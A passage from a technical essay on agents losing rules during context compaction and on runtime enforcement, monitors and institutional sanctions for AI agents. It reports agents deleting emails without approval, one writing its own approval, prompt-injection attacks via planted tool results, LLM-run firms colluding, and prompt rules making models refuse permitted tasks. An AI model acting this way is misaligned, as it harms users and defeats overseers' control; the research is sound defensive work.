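Wang and colleagues measured how often rules survive compaction on a larger scale, with an evaluation suite called CONPACT. They wrote 15 rules and placed each one at the start of 50 long chats, 50 tool-use sessions and 50 web-research sessions. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still stated the rule. It agreed with a human on all 50 summaries that both examined.

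The summaries kept 17% of the rules on average, but the results varied widely. With OpenClaw's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in the research sessions and 6.7% in the chats. The other compaction methods averaged only about 6%, partly because one keeps just the last five turns and another only deletes individual words. The chats may be harder than real ones, because the experimenters made each of them by joining about 128 shorter conversations. But in a separate test on 126 rules from real software projects, the best method kept only 28.6%.

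Rules survived more often when they came late in the history. In the tool-use sessions, one method kept 36% of rules from the beginning, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. Rules also survived more often in shorter histories, and the better methods kept around 90% of them in tool-use sessions of 10,000 tokens.

A summary can keep a rule that the agent then ignores, so Wang and colleagues also tested behaviour. They gave the model a request and two possible responses, one of which broke the rule. If the rule was to show drafts before sending anything, the request might be to email Sarah, and the model had to choose between showing a draft and sending the email. From the answers they calculated effective retention:

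effective retention = (c_compacted − c_none) / (c_restored − c_none)

Each c is the share of answers that comply with the rule. For c_compacted, the model works from a summary of a history that contained the rule. For c_none, it sees a full history that never contained the rule. For c_restored, the experimenters add the rule immediately after the summary. A value of 1 means the model complies as often with the compacted context as it does with the rule restored, and 0 means the rule has no remaining effect.

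With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, the result for tool-use sessions was

(60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) ≈ 0.28

Compliance was 60.7%, but the model picked the compliant answer 46.1% of the time without any rule. With this baseline subtracted, only about 28% of the rule's possible effect remained.

### Frontier agents on long tasks

These experiments were designed to expose lost rules, mostly with small or mid-sized models. In October 2026, Salle and colleagues published a study of what stronger agents lose through compaction on long, realistic tasks. The agents had to replicate machine-learning papers, rebuild existing programs from scratch, and train small language models. All ran in the same harness, which compacted the context at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

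Compaction did little harm to the best agents' scores. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest, yet scored about the same. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were similarly stable. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score for replicating papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest threshold. None of the alternative compaction methods consistently beat an ordinary summary written by the agent's own model, and some were worse. When a smaller model wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score for replicating papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

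The summaries preserved the agents' rules less reliably. The program-building tasks had three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

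Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". An agent that forgets what it has built can reread its files, but it can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation. The scores also measure the finished product and not how the agent made it, so a company that judges its agents only by their results could fail to notice that they are losing rules.

Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in real coding sessions. They extracted 269 user instructions from 44 sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries dropped 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A second model, judging the same summaries more strictly, put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%. The document team's Rule 1 is about how to work, so it is the kind of instruction that summaries dropped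 more often.

The content of the rules may help explain why 81% survived in the coding sessions and 17% in CONPACT. Many of the coding instructions described the product itself, which any useful summary has to cover, whereas each CONPACT rule was unrelated to the rest of a very long history. How many rules survive depends heavily on the rule, the model and the work, so neither percentage would be a safe estimate for a new system.

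Salle and colleagues also looked at whether agents broke rules that the summaries had dropped. In the program-building tasks, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) if the latest summary had omitted it, and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) if the summary had kept it. In the coding sessions, among instructions that became relevant again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both comparisons, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Compaction was clearly not the main cause for Claude Opus 4.6, because in 10 of its 12 rule-breaking runs it broke a rule before the first compaction.

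This is compatible with Chen's 38%. Chen asked every agent to do the forbidden thing soon after it lost the rule, whereas an agent rebuilding a program may go a long time without a reason to use the internet. The danger from a lost rule therefore depends on how often the work gives the agent a reason to break it. Rule 1 applies every time the document team's sender handles a file, so the sender's work is closer to Chen's tests than to the program-building tasks.

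### When the agent neglects a rule it can still see

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context. In CONPACT's tool-use sessions, gpt-oss-120b complied 98% of the time when the rule came right after a short summary, but only 65% of the time when it came at the start of a full history of 100,000 tokens. Compacting that history with OpenClaw's prompt lowered compliance to 61%. Most of the shortfall therefore existed before compaction could delete the rule.

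Chen found no such neglect, as every model followed every rule still in its context. But those contexts were far shorter, and the long version that Chen tried with GLM-5.1 had only about 5,900 tokens. Chen also cites Gamage (2026), who found that agents became more likely to break prohibitions as conversations grew longer and attributed this to weaker attention.

Avoiding compaction isn't enough, because the rule stays in the context but gets buried in an ever longer history. In CONPACT, compacting the history and then adding the rule at the end gave the best results, with compliance of 93.5–99.7%.

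### Ways to keep a rule through compaction

The simplest remedy is to put the rule in the system message, which many harnesses leave out of compaction. Chen gave three models the same organisational rules in different parts of the context. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for rules in a user's message, 45 for rules in stored memory and 33 for rules in a tool's output, but not at all for rules in the system message. The document team's engineers could protect Rule 1 this way from the start. But this doesn't help with rules that arrive during the work, as Yue's did, unless the harness moves them into the part it doesn't compact.

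Asking for better summaries helps less. Wang and colleagues added an explicit request to preserve every lasting rule and tested the new prompt on the chats. The share of rules kept rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another, but the summaries still left out most rules.

Chen proposes constraint pinning, in which the harness copies each rule into a separate store that compaction cannot affect, inserts it word for word after every summary, and checks that it is still there. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. In the main test, violations fell to 0% for all seven models. Pinning did not make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full context but not pinned.

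In later tests, agents still broke the rule in 17% of 60 episodes when a recent message falsely claimed to cancel it. A label saying that conversation could not override the rule reduced this to 10%, or about four fewer episodes. A model that receives only text cannot reliably determine who has the authority to change a rule, so Chen recommends handling such changes through a separate channel. Pinning also works only for rules that someone can quote, so it could not preserve the original reviewer's unwritten habit of reading the annexes.

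A person or a program also has to recognise which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a separate constraint extractor, a small language model that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instruction to a list. The harness attaches this list to every new summary. This method kept 90–95% of rules in the three kinds of conversation and raised compliance from about 54% to 93–96%.

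The test was fairly easy in one respect, because each rule began with the words "For the rest of this session". The extractor ignores instructions that aren't clearly meant to last, so it may miss more casually worded ones. It also reads only what users write, so it would not list a rule that reached an agent through a policy document or a message from a colleague.

In Chen and colleagues' system, Slipstream, the agent keeps working from its full context while another model writes the summary. A judge then compares the summary with the agent's latest steps and corrects it if it lacks something those steps relied on. Slipstream improved accuracy on coding and browsing tasks by up to 8.8 percentage points. It is less suited to protecting rules, because the judge checks the summary against only two to four steps on average. If none of those steps involves sending a file, the judge has no evidence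 that Rule 1 is missing.

All these methods try to keep the rule in the agent's context, but the agent still has to obey it. When Wang and colleagues repeated an instruction like Yue's in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13 out of 100. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool and eventually deleted eight emails. The tool carried out every call it received, so the inbox was protected only if the agent waited for approval.

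## Checking every action while the system runs

In Wang and colleagues' inbox test, the harness could have passed each deletion to a separate program that looked up whether the user had approved it. Even if the agent had lost the instruction to wait, or made up an approval, the program would have blocked the deletion.

Runtime enforcement is attractive mainly because the check doesn't depend on what the agent remembers or which model it runs on. Engineers only have to recognise a forbidden action when an agent proposes one, without predicting what the agent will do or searching every possible run.

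### Rule 1 as an automaton

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider described such checks as security automata. A security automaton reads each action a program is about to take. If the automaton has a transition for that action from its current state, the action goes ahead and the automaton moves to its next state. Otherwise, the automaton stops the program before the action happens.

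For Rule 1, the automaton's state is the set S of approved files, which starts empty. It reads two kinds of event:

- approve(f), which only the reviewer can trigger, adds file f to S.
- send(f) leaves S unchanged if f is in S. Otherwise there is no transition.

With n files, this automaton has 2^n possible states. A model checker might have to search all of them, but an enforcer only stores the current one. The harness keeps S in its own records, so the set takes up no room in any agent's context. Here is one run:

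| Step | What happens | S afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve(17) | {17} | allow |
| 2 | send(17) | {17} | allow |
| 3 | The harness compacts the sender's context, and the summary omits Rule 1 | {17} | none needed |
| 4 | The provider replaces the sender's model | {17} | none needed |
| 5 | send(18) | {17} | block |
| 6 | approve(18) | {17, 18} | allow |
| 7 | send(18) | {17, 18} | allow |

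The automaton doesn't read steps 3 and 4. Its verdict at step 5 depends only on whether file 18 is in {17}, so the same call from the original sender, with its full context and old model, would have received the same verdict. The two senders may still differ in how often they make that call. A sender that still had Rule 1 in its context would probably have waited for step 6.

Engineers can extend the automaton in the same way. To cover files that change after approval, for example, they could add an event edit(f) that removes f from S.

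*Proof-Carrying Contracts* proves a general version of this result for a gate that checks every tool call. The contract holds at every moment from its start until it closes, whatever calls the agent requests and in whatever order. The proof makes no assumptions about why the agent requests those calls, but it does assume that the engineers' models cover every state the run can reach, including states that outside events cause.

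### What happens when the model gets worse

Xiao and colleagues tested something close to step 4. Their system, ContrAgent, compiles temporal-logic rules into automata and checks each tool call against them. They ran Google's gemini-2.5-flash on 40 customer-service tasks in each of seven domains, such as banking and hotels. The operating procedures permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
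|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Automata check each call | 90% | 98% |

Switching to gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a weaker model, reduced the share of forbidden tasks blocked from 94% to 45% when the rules were in the prompt. With the automata, the share stayed at 98%. The share of permitted tasks completed under the automata fell from 90% to 68%, because checking a weak model's actions doesn't make it better at completing tasks.

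Putting the rules in the prompt also made the stronger model refuse too much. It completed only 18% of the permitted tasks that had ten or more rules, compared with at least 77% when the automata enforced the rules. A long list of prohibitions seems to make a model more cautious in general, whereas an automaton interferes only with calls that break a rule.

The test conditions favoured ContrAgent because Xiao and colleagues built the automata from the benchmark's own published procedures. The 98% therefore doesn't show how well a company would write down its own rules. When they ran the automata over 5,435 recorded runs in which various models had broken the procedures, the automata caught only about 75% of those runs, and they attribute the misses to gaps in the rules. ContrAgent grew out of open-source software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers also work.

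### What a check can learn from an unfinished run

Schneider proved that a mechanism limited to watching a run and stopping it can enforce only safety properties. It has to base each decision on the run so far, and stopping the run rules out any continuation that would have satisfied the rule. To avoid stopping acceptable runs, it has to wait until no continuation could satisfy the rule. With a liveness property, some continuation always could, so the mechanism can never stop the run.

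Runtime monitors have the same limit, even though they only report. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) gives a monitor three possible verdicts: "true" if every continuation of the run so far satisfies the property, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

For Rule 1, the monitor starts with "inconclusive" and changes to "false" if an unapproved file leaves the company. It never reaches "true", because the sender could always break the rule later. The requirement that the reviewer approve at least one file can become true but never false. For Rule 2, the verdict stays inconclusive forever, because the team may still explain an old refusal and may fail to explain a future one. Researchers call such a property non-monitorable, because watching the system can never establish whether the property holds.

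ContrAgent avoids this problem by relying on sessions that end. When a session is about to close, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any pending duty and only then records a failure. This works for a customer-service conversation, but a team of agents that runs for months may have no clear end.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

An enforcer can do more if it doesn't have to stop the run. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes enforcers that can suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action that the program never proposed. Most enforcers for language-model agents can already do the first. When ContrAgent blocks a call, it sends the agent a message explaining which step is missing, and the agent can try again.

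Ligatti and colleagues require that an edit automaton's output always obey the rule, and that the automaton leave a run essentially unchanged if the run already obeys the rule. Without the second requirement, an automaton could perfectly enforce Rule 1 by suppressing every email.

With these powers, an enforcer can uphold some liveness properties too. For Rule 2, it could hold back each refusal until the team has written an explanation, then send both together. But if the explanation never came, the customer would hear nothing, which technically satisfies Rule 2 but is probably worse than a refusal without an explanation. Holding actions back is also awkward when an agent needs the result of one tool call before it can choose the next.

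A deadline avoids these problems because it turns Rule 2 into a safety property and sets exactly when the enforcer must act. The enforcer's options then depend on what is counted toward the deadline.

Some deadlines count the agent's actions. Xiao and colleagues give the form

G (trigger → X tool)

where X means "at the agent's next action". After the trigger, ContrAgent asks the agent to call the required tool and rejects anything else. The engineers could use this to make the handler explain each refusal before it opens another request. A limit of five actions would work in the same way, with the enforcer rejecting everything but the explanation at the fifth. However, an agent that does nothing at all never reaches the limit.

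Other deadlines are measured in hours or days, and an enforcer can't stop time from passing. It has to insert an action before the time runs out. For example, the document team's harness could send a standard letter. A deadline therefore makes Rule 2 enforceable in practice only if the enforcer can act on its own.

### Rules about where information came from

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2026) is one of the simpler systems for language-model agents. Each of its rules has a trigger, a condition and a response. For Rule 1, the trigger would be a call to the email tool, the condition would be that the file is not on the approved list, and the response would be to block the call. This format is easy to write and read, and it suits rules that depend on one action and a few known facts.

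Other rules depend on how information travelled through the team. Suppose an outsider hides an instruction in a request to attach the salary file to the team's reply. The handler passes the request on in an ordinary message, and the sender opens the salary file and writes an email. The email call itself contains no sign that an outsider prompted it.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a system called FORGE for such cases. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Before an action goes ahead, FORGE checks it against rules in Datalog, a database query language that can follow a chain of arrows of any length. In plain English, one of these policies is:

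1. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
2. An event carries secrets if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries secrets.
3. Block any email to an outsider that is both tainted and carries secrets.

In the document team, the first rule would carry the taint from the outsider's request through the handler's message to the sender's email. Palumbo and colleagues say that AgentSpec and several similar systems don't track dependencies between agents.

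FORGE treats a model's output as dependent on everything in the history that the model received. A summary is also a model's output, so if the harness reports the compaction step to FORGE, the labels should survive compaction even if the rule in the agent's context does not. Because FORGE assumes this dependence, it sometimes blocks an email that the untrusted text had no real effect on.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a forbidden action never runs, provided that every action the policy covers passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. Either condition can fail in a real deployment.

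### How well FORGE works, and what it costs

One test used a team of five agents to examine whether a class of drugs is linked to a health problem. Agents were supposed to get a supervisor's approval before querying the US Food and Drug Administration's database. Over 15 trials without FORGE, they made 40 unauthorised queries. With FORGE they made none, and the team still reached the correct answer in all 15 trials. The average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59, mainly because agents blocked by FORGE had to request approval and try again.

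Enforcement can also help agents complete more tasks. On customer-service tasks for an airline, three models completed an average of 81.5% with FORGE and 74.7% without it. The prompts contained the full policy in both cases, but FORGE also warned an agent when it was about to make a mistake. GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. On tasks for an online shop, the average rose by only about one percentage point.

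Protection against hidden instructions was more expensive. Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in tool results, with GPT-4o as the agent. Each configuration went through 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs five times. The table shows the results when the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is a simple defence in its own right:

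| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Plus a filter on which tools the agent may use | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| Plus FORGE with a provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| Plus FORGE with a strict information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |

FORGE enforced both policies in the last two rows, so the gap between 62.5% and 33.2% comes from the policies, not the enforcement mechanism. The strict policy bans any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. The provenance policy checks whether the user requested the particular action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. Even so, the provenance policy kept the agent from completing about a quarter of the ordinary tasks it would otherwise have finished.

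Xiao and colleagues found another way that enforcing a rule can do more harm than good. They used ContrAgent, which can grade finished runs as well as control live ones, on recorded customer-service work by Claude 3.7. Between 97% and 99% of the successful runs broke the written policy's rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Enforcing the policy literally would have interrupted almost every successful run, probably without benefiting any customer.

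The checks are quick. FORGE's monitor took a median of 0.19 milliseconds per decision with 32 agents running at once, a tiny fraction of the time a model needs to write a sentence.

### Duties, waivers and conflicting rules

Most of these policies determine only whether an action may go ahead. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations also need rules about what must happen afterwards. Deontic logic covers permission, prohibition and duty. The paper's system, AgenticRei, can express all three, as well as dispensations, which release an agent from a duty in particular circumstances.

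In one example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the head of security. AgenticRei allows the installation, adds a description of the duty to the tool result, and registers a deadline. If the agent misses the deadline, the system alerts someone. The document team's engineers could write Rule 2 in this form. It would permit an agent to refuse a request but require it to explain the refusal within two working days, and it could include a dispensation for spam.

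The agent still has to perform the duty, and compaction can remove the reminder from its context, as it can any other tool result. But the deadline is registered outside the agent, so someone will find out if the agent misses it.

A company with many rules also needs a way to settle conflicts between them. Joshi and colleagues let the policy state which rule has priority. For example, a company could ban the export of regulated data but give priority to a rule that permits it for agents with a credential from the compliance office. Kaul, Lan and Gupta's *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) instead describes a system, AgentBound, that checks each action against three authorities: the access the owner has delegated, the owner's rules of behaviour, and the website's description of what the action does. AgentBound applies the strictest verdict, so no approval can override a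 denial.

Kaul and colleagues' method is safer if someone writes a careless exception, because the exception can't cancel another authority's denial. But it doesn't suit a company that wants its compliance office to overrule a general ban. Priorities allow this, but a single rule given the wrong priority can override every rule ranked below it.

Joshi and colleagues support their case with example policies and a prototype but don't report a trial with working agents. The prototype reached each decision in under 10 milliseconds in preliminary measurements, but it only simulated credential checks.

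### One function for all of these checks

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a common form for such policies. Each policy j is a function

π_j(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner. P is its path, meaning the steps it has already taken. The proposed next action is s\*, and Σ is the state of the organisation, which includes facts that no single agent's path contains. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy.

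For Rule 1, the function is 0 if the file is in the set of approved files and 1 if it isn't. The reviewer's approvals have to come from Σ because they are not on the sender's own path. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisers' information away from its traders. Two agents can each stay within their permissions and still together pass information from the advisers to the traders, and only a record that covers both agents would show it.

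The function must be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same four inputs can reproduce any decision. An enforcer rarely needs the whole path and can instead keep a few running values, such as whether anyone has approved the action and how sensitive the data has been so far.

The enforcer combines the policies into a single score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − π_n)

If one policy assigns an email a violation probability of 0.1 and another assigns it 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Kaptein and colleagues call this the probability of at least one violation, but that is only correct if the violations are independent. If two policies each assign a probability of 0.5 because of the same attachment, the score is 0.75, although the chance that the attachment breaks the rules may be just 0.5.

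The organisation then tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of violations below a limit. It needs both goals because an enforcer that blocked every action would prevent all violations but also stop the agents from doing any useful work.

Kaptein and colleagues use this form to compare older methods. Access control is a special case that depends only on the agent's identity and the type of action, so it can bar the sender from using the email tool but can't allow the tool for approved files only. They also call prompts a special case in the abstract, but in the body of the paper they write that prompting "is not a case at all". The second description fits their definition better, because a prompt makes some actions less likely but doesn't evaluate the action the agent then proposes.

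They also claim that if a rule depends on earlier steps, it can only be enforced at runtime. This is true of agents that choose their own order of steps, but not of fixed workflows, where engineers can prove beforehand that every path to the email tool goes through the reviewer.

The weakest part of the proposal is the probabilities. One of the example policies scores an outgoing email by dividing the highest sensitivity level the agent has touched by the highest level that exists. If the most sensitive file the agent has read is level 3 on a five-level scale, the email scores 0.6, but there is no reason to think 60% of such emails are violations. Kaptein and colleagues list calibration as an open problem and report no experiments.

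### Contracts that allow for some drift

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, brought probability in differently, with contracts that tolerate small lapses. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, restate the framework and test one of its assumptions. A contract has hard rules, which the agent must never break, and soft rules, which it may break if it recovers in time. It also has three numbers, p, δ and k. The agent satisfies the contract if both of these are true:

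1. With probability at least p, it breaks no hard rule during the session.
2. With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it keeps falls below 1 − δ, it gets back to that level within k steps.

Suppose the document team's sender has ten soft rules about the style of its explanations, with δ = 0.1 and k = 3. It can break one of them indefinitely, but if it breaks two at once, it has three steps to recover.

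The framework also gives each agent a drift score between 0 and 1. By default, 60% of the score is the weighted share of rules the agent is breaking, and 40% is the difference between its recent mix of actions and the mix in a well-behaved reference session. Bhardwaj and colleagues model the score D as a quantity that random shocks push around while recovery pulls it back:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

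Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts by itself, γ is the strength of recovery, and σ is the size of the random shocks, which come from a standard mathematical model of noise, W. Recovery grows with the score, so the two forces balance when D = α/γ. Once the process has settled, that is its average, and the chance of exceeding the average by more than η is limited:

P(D > α/γ + η) ≤ exp(−γη²/σ²)

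With α = 0.02, γ = 0.2 and σ = 0.05, for example, the average drift is 0.1. The chance that the score is above 0.3 at a given moment is at most exp(−3.2), or about 4%.

This bound assumes that α, γ and σ are positive and stay constant. A model update could change all three, and engineers who kept using the old values would get the wrong bound. The bound also assumes Gaussian noise, which lets the modelled score fall below 0, though a real score can't. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* treats this as a simplification, and it matters little when the average is well away from the limits.

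The bound may also be weaker than it appears. Bhardwaj and colleagues' design criterion is γ > α, because this keeps the average drift below 1. Since 1 is the worst score an agent can get, a useful contract needs recovery to be many times stronger than drift. An average can also hide a rule that an agent always breaks. If a sender always breaks one of 20 equally weighted rules, this adds only 0.03 to its score. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* describes the framework as an initial step and says that a quantitative theorem on how well contracts withstand drift is still missing.

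The original framework multiplies the reliabilities of the agents in a team, which assumes that one agent's failures don't make another's more likely. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption on 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together in 90% of the cases where either failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing that model from another company didn't reduce it significantly further.

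This matters most when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If two agents each fail on 10% of tasks and their failures are independent, both fail on 1% of tasks. With the overlap Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, both would fail on about 9.5%, so the second agent would catch very few of the first's mistakes. A company that wants its reviewer to notice the request handler's errors should therefore run the two on different models.

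Automatic recovery would weaken a contract if it worked by relaxing the contract's thresholds. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, argue against relaxing thresholds in runtime checks generally, because an attacker could induce the system to do so and accept an action that is too risky. In their design, each stage of checking can tighten the limits on an agent but never loosen them. They have not yet tested this design experimentally.

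The definitions in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* remove part of this worry. They define recovery as corrective action by the agent, such as sending a customer a better explanation. Recovery doesn't change δ, k or the rules, and it isn't available for hard rules. But an agent could still keep breaking its soft rules for as long as it runs without breaching the contract, provided it recovers within k steps each time. Engineers should make Rule 1 a hard rule, because no corrective action can bring back a file that the sender has emailed.

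## Putting the rules in a shared institution instead of the agents

The automaton for Rule 1 accepts approvals only from the reviewer. If the company replaces the reviewer during the run, someone has to enter in the enforcer which agent is now the reviewer and what the old one left undone. Checking single actions doesn't provide this information, because it concerns who belongs to the team and its members' obligations to one another.

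Researchers who studied open systems, in which agents join and leave while the system runs, met this problem long before language-model agents existed. Different people may have built the agents for different purposes, so the system's designers can't inspect a newcomer's code or rely on what it remembers. They therefore attach the rules to roles such as "reviewer" and keep the records in a shared institution outside the agents. Any agent that takes on a role becomes subject to its rules.

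### Roles, scenes and governors

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presents software for running such electronic institutions. The designers first write a specification that divides the work into scenes, which are meetings between agents in particular roles. Each scene's protocol is a graph in which the nodes are states of the conversation and each arrow is either a message that one role may send to another or a time limit running out. The specification also defines how agents may move between scenes, how many may hold each role, and which messages create obligations. In the paper's auction example, a buyer who accepts an offer is then obliged to pay.

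The agents never communicate directly. AMELI assigns each one a governor, a program that handles all of its dealings with the others:

1. The agent asks its governor to send a message.
2. The governor forwards the request to the scene's manager, another program, which compares it with the protocol and with what has happened in the scene so far.
3. If the message is valid, the manager updates the state of the scene and delivers the message through the recipients' governors. Otherwise nothing changes, and the governor tells the agent that the attempt failed.

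In one run of the auction, a buyer named BIGWire tried to bid for zero units at 18 euros. This violated a constraint in the specification, so the bid never reached the other traders.

The document team could work the same way. Only an agent in the reviewer role could send "approve file 18", and "send file 18" would be valid only after that message. When a new sender joined, its governor would send it the current state of the scene and a list of who else was there. The new sender could not break the protocol's rules, even if its predecessor's handoff note was wrong. AMELI also reads the specification from a file, so the company could change the rules without changing any agent.

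Obligations are less secure than permissions in this design because AMELI records each obligation as belonging to a particular agent rather than to its role. If the handler refuses a request and crashes before writing the explanation, the obligation to explain the refusal to the customer remains assigned to an agent that no longer exists. The company would have to add a rule that transfers such obligations to the next handler.

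### Blocking an act or punishing it

An institution can implement a rule by regimentation, where the forbidden act can't take effect (as with BIGWire's bid), or by sanctions, where the act takes effect and the institution penalises the agent afterwards. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, contrast regimentation with "enforcement", but that word would be confusing here because "runtime enforcement" means blocking.

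Regimentation requires almost nothing of newcomers, who may be hostile, incompetent or unaware of the rule, but every act has to pass through the institution, which must be able to recognise a violation before it happens. With sanctions, the institution needs only evidence after the event, but newcomers must understand the penalty, care about it, and be unable to escape it by leaving and rejoining under another name. Human traders usually care about money, but a language-model agent may not unless its instructions or training give it a reason to.

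Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007) objected in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* that most existing systems severely limited agents' autonomy by constraining their behaviour. An agent constrained this way can't break a rule even in an emergency. For Rule 1 this seems acceptable, since no penalty can bring back an emailed file. Sanctions are better suited to harms that emerge only from a pattern, such as two firms dividing a market between them without either one doing anything that would be wrong by itself.

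### Fining firms that divide up a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested sanctions on simulated firms run by language models. Two firms sell the same two goods and choose how much of each to make every round. The more of a good they make between them, the lower its price. Economists call this Cournot competition. The firms can't talk to each other, but they see past quantities, prices and profits.

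The experiment was modelled on a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. The language models tended to divide the market, each specialising in its cheaper good. Under that study's figures, they had a clear incentive to do so. The price of a good was 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity, and a unit cost 40 to make for the firm with the advantage and 50 for its rival. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's, it produces about 46.7 units of its cheaper good and 26.7 of the other, and earns about 1,444 per round. If each makes only its cheaper good, it produces 60 units and earns 1,800. The total quantity of each good then falls from about 73.3 units to 60, and its price rises from about 63.3 to 70.

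Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give this condition for sanctions to deter collusion:

pS ≥ Δπ

Δπ is the extra profit per round from collusion, p is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty within the monitoring window, and S is the expected cost of that penalty. In the example, Δπ is about 356, so if p is one half, the penalty has to cost at least 712. But the condition compares the gain from one round with a penalty that may take several rounds to arrive. Firms that collude for three rounds before there is enough evidence gain about 1,067, which the penalty would have to outweigh.

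The institution in the experiment is a public graph of the states a firm can be in (active, warned, fined and suspended), with paths back to active. An ordinary program looks for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating the market for a good. Another program then changes the firm's state, following only the graph's arrows, and logs every step. Fines are 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm must stop producing for several rounds. Every round, both firms receive a notice about their status and how to recover from a penalty.

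The experimenters compared this institution with a ban on collusion written into the prompt and with no rules at all. They paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each with itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings ran 15 times per condition. The experimenters scored collusion in tiers from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms specialised and how concentrated the market for each good became.

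| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The ban had no reliable effect, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. Rules in the prompt worked much better in Xiao and colleagues' customer-service tasks, but those agents had no profits to gain from breaking them. The institution lowered the average tier in all six pairings. If the institution had no effect, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 2 in 64, or about 3%. This measures the evidence more fairly than the tiny p-values from treating all 90 runs as independent, because runs of the same pairing have a lot in common.

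The sanctions mostly corrected firms after the fact. The institution took action in 81 of its 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The first action came around the fifth round on average. If the document team's Rule 1 relied on sanctions like these, files would have left the company before any sanction came in most runs.

It is also unclear how much the buyers gained. The collusion tier measures concentration and specialisation, which the detector also looks for, so the lower tiers show only that firms did less of what got them fined. Average profits fell by 16%, but some of that drop may be the fines themselves. Firms under the institution also received a new notice each round, while the ban was a fixed text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to stay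 just below the thresholds. No firms entered or left the market in the experiment, so it doesn't show how such an institution would handle newcomers.

### Rules as signed, versioned records

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, return to blocking, but also make the rules themselves part of the institution's records. They want to prevent what they call constraint drift, in which a rule loses its force during the work even though it may still appear in the first prompt and the final report. They describe five kinds, which could affect the document team as follows:

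| Kind of drift | Example |
|---|---|
| Memory | A summary shortens "send approved files" to "send the files". |
| Authority | The sender has permission to read the approval log and starts writing to it. |
| Information flow | The handler quotes a confidential file in a message to the sender. |
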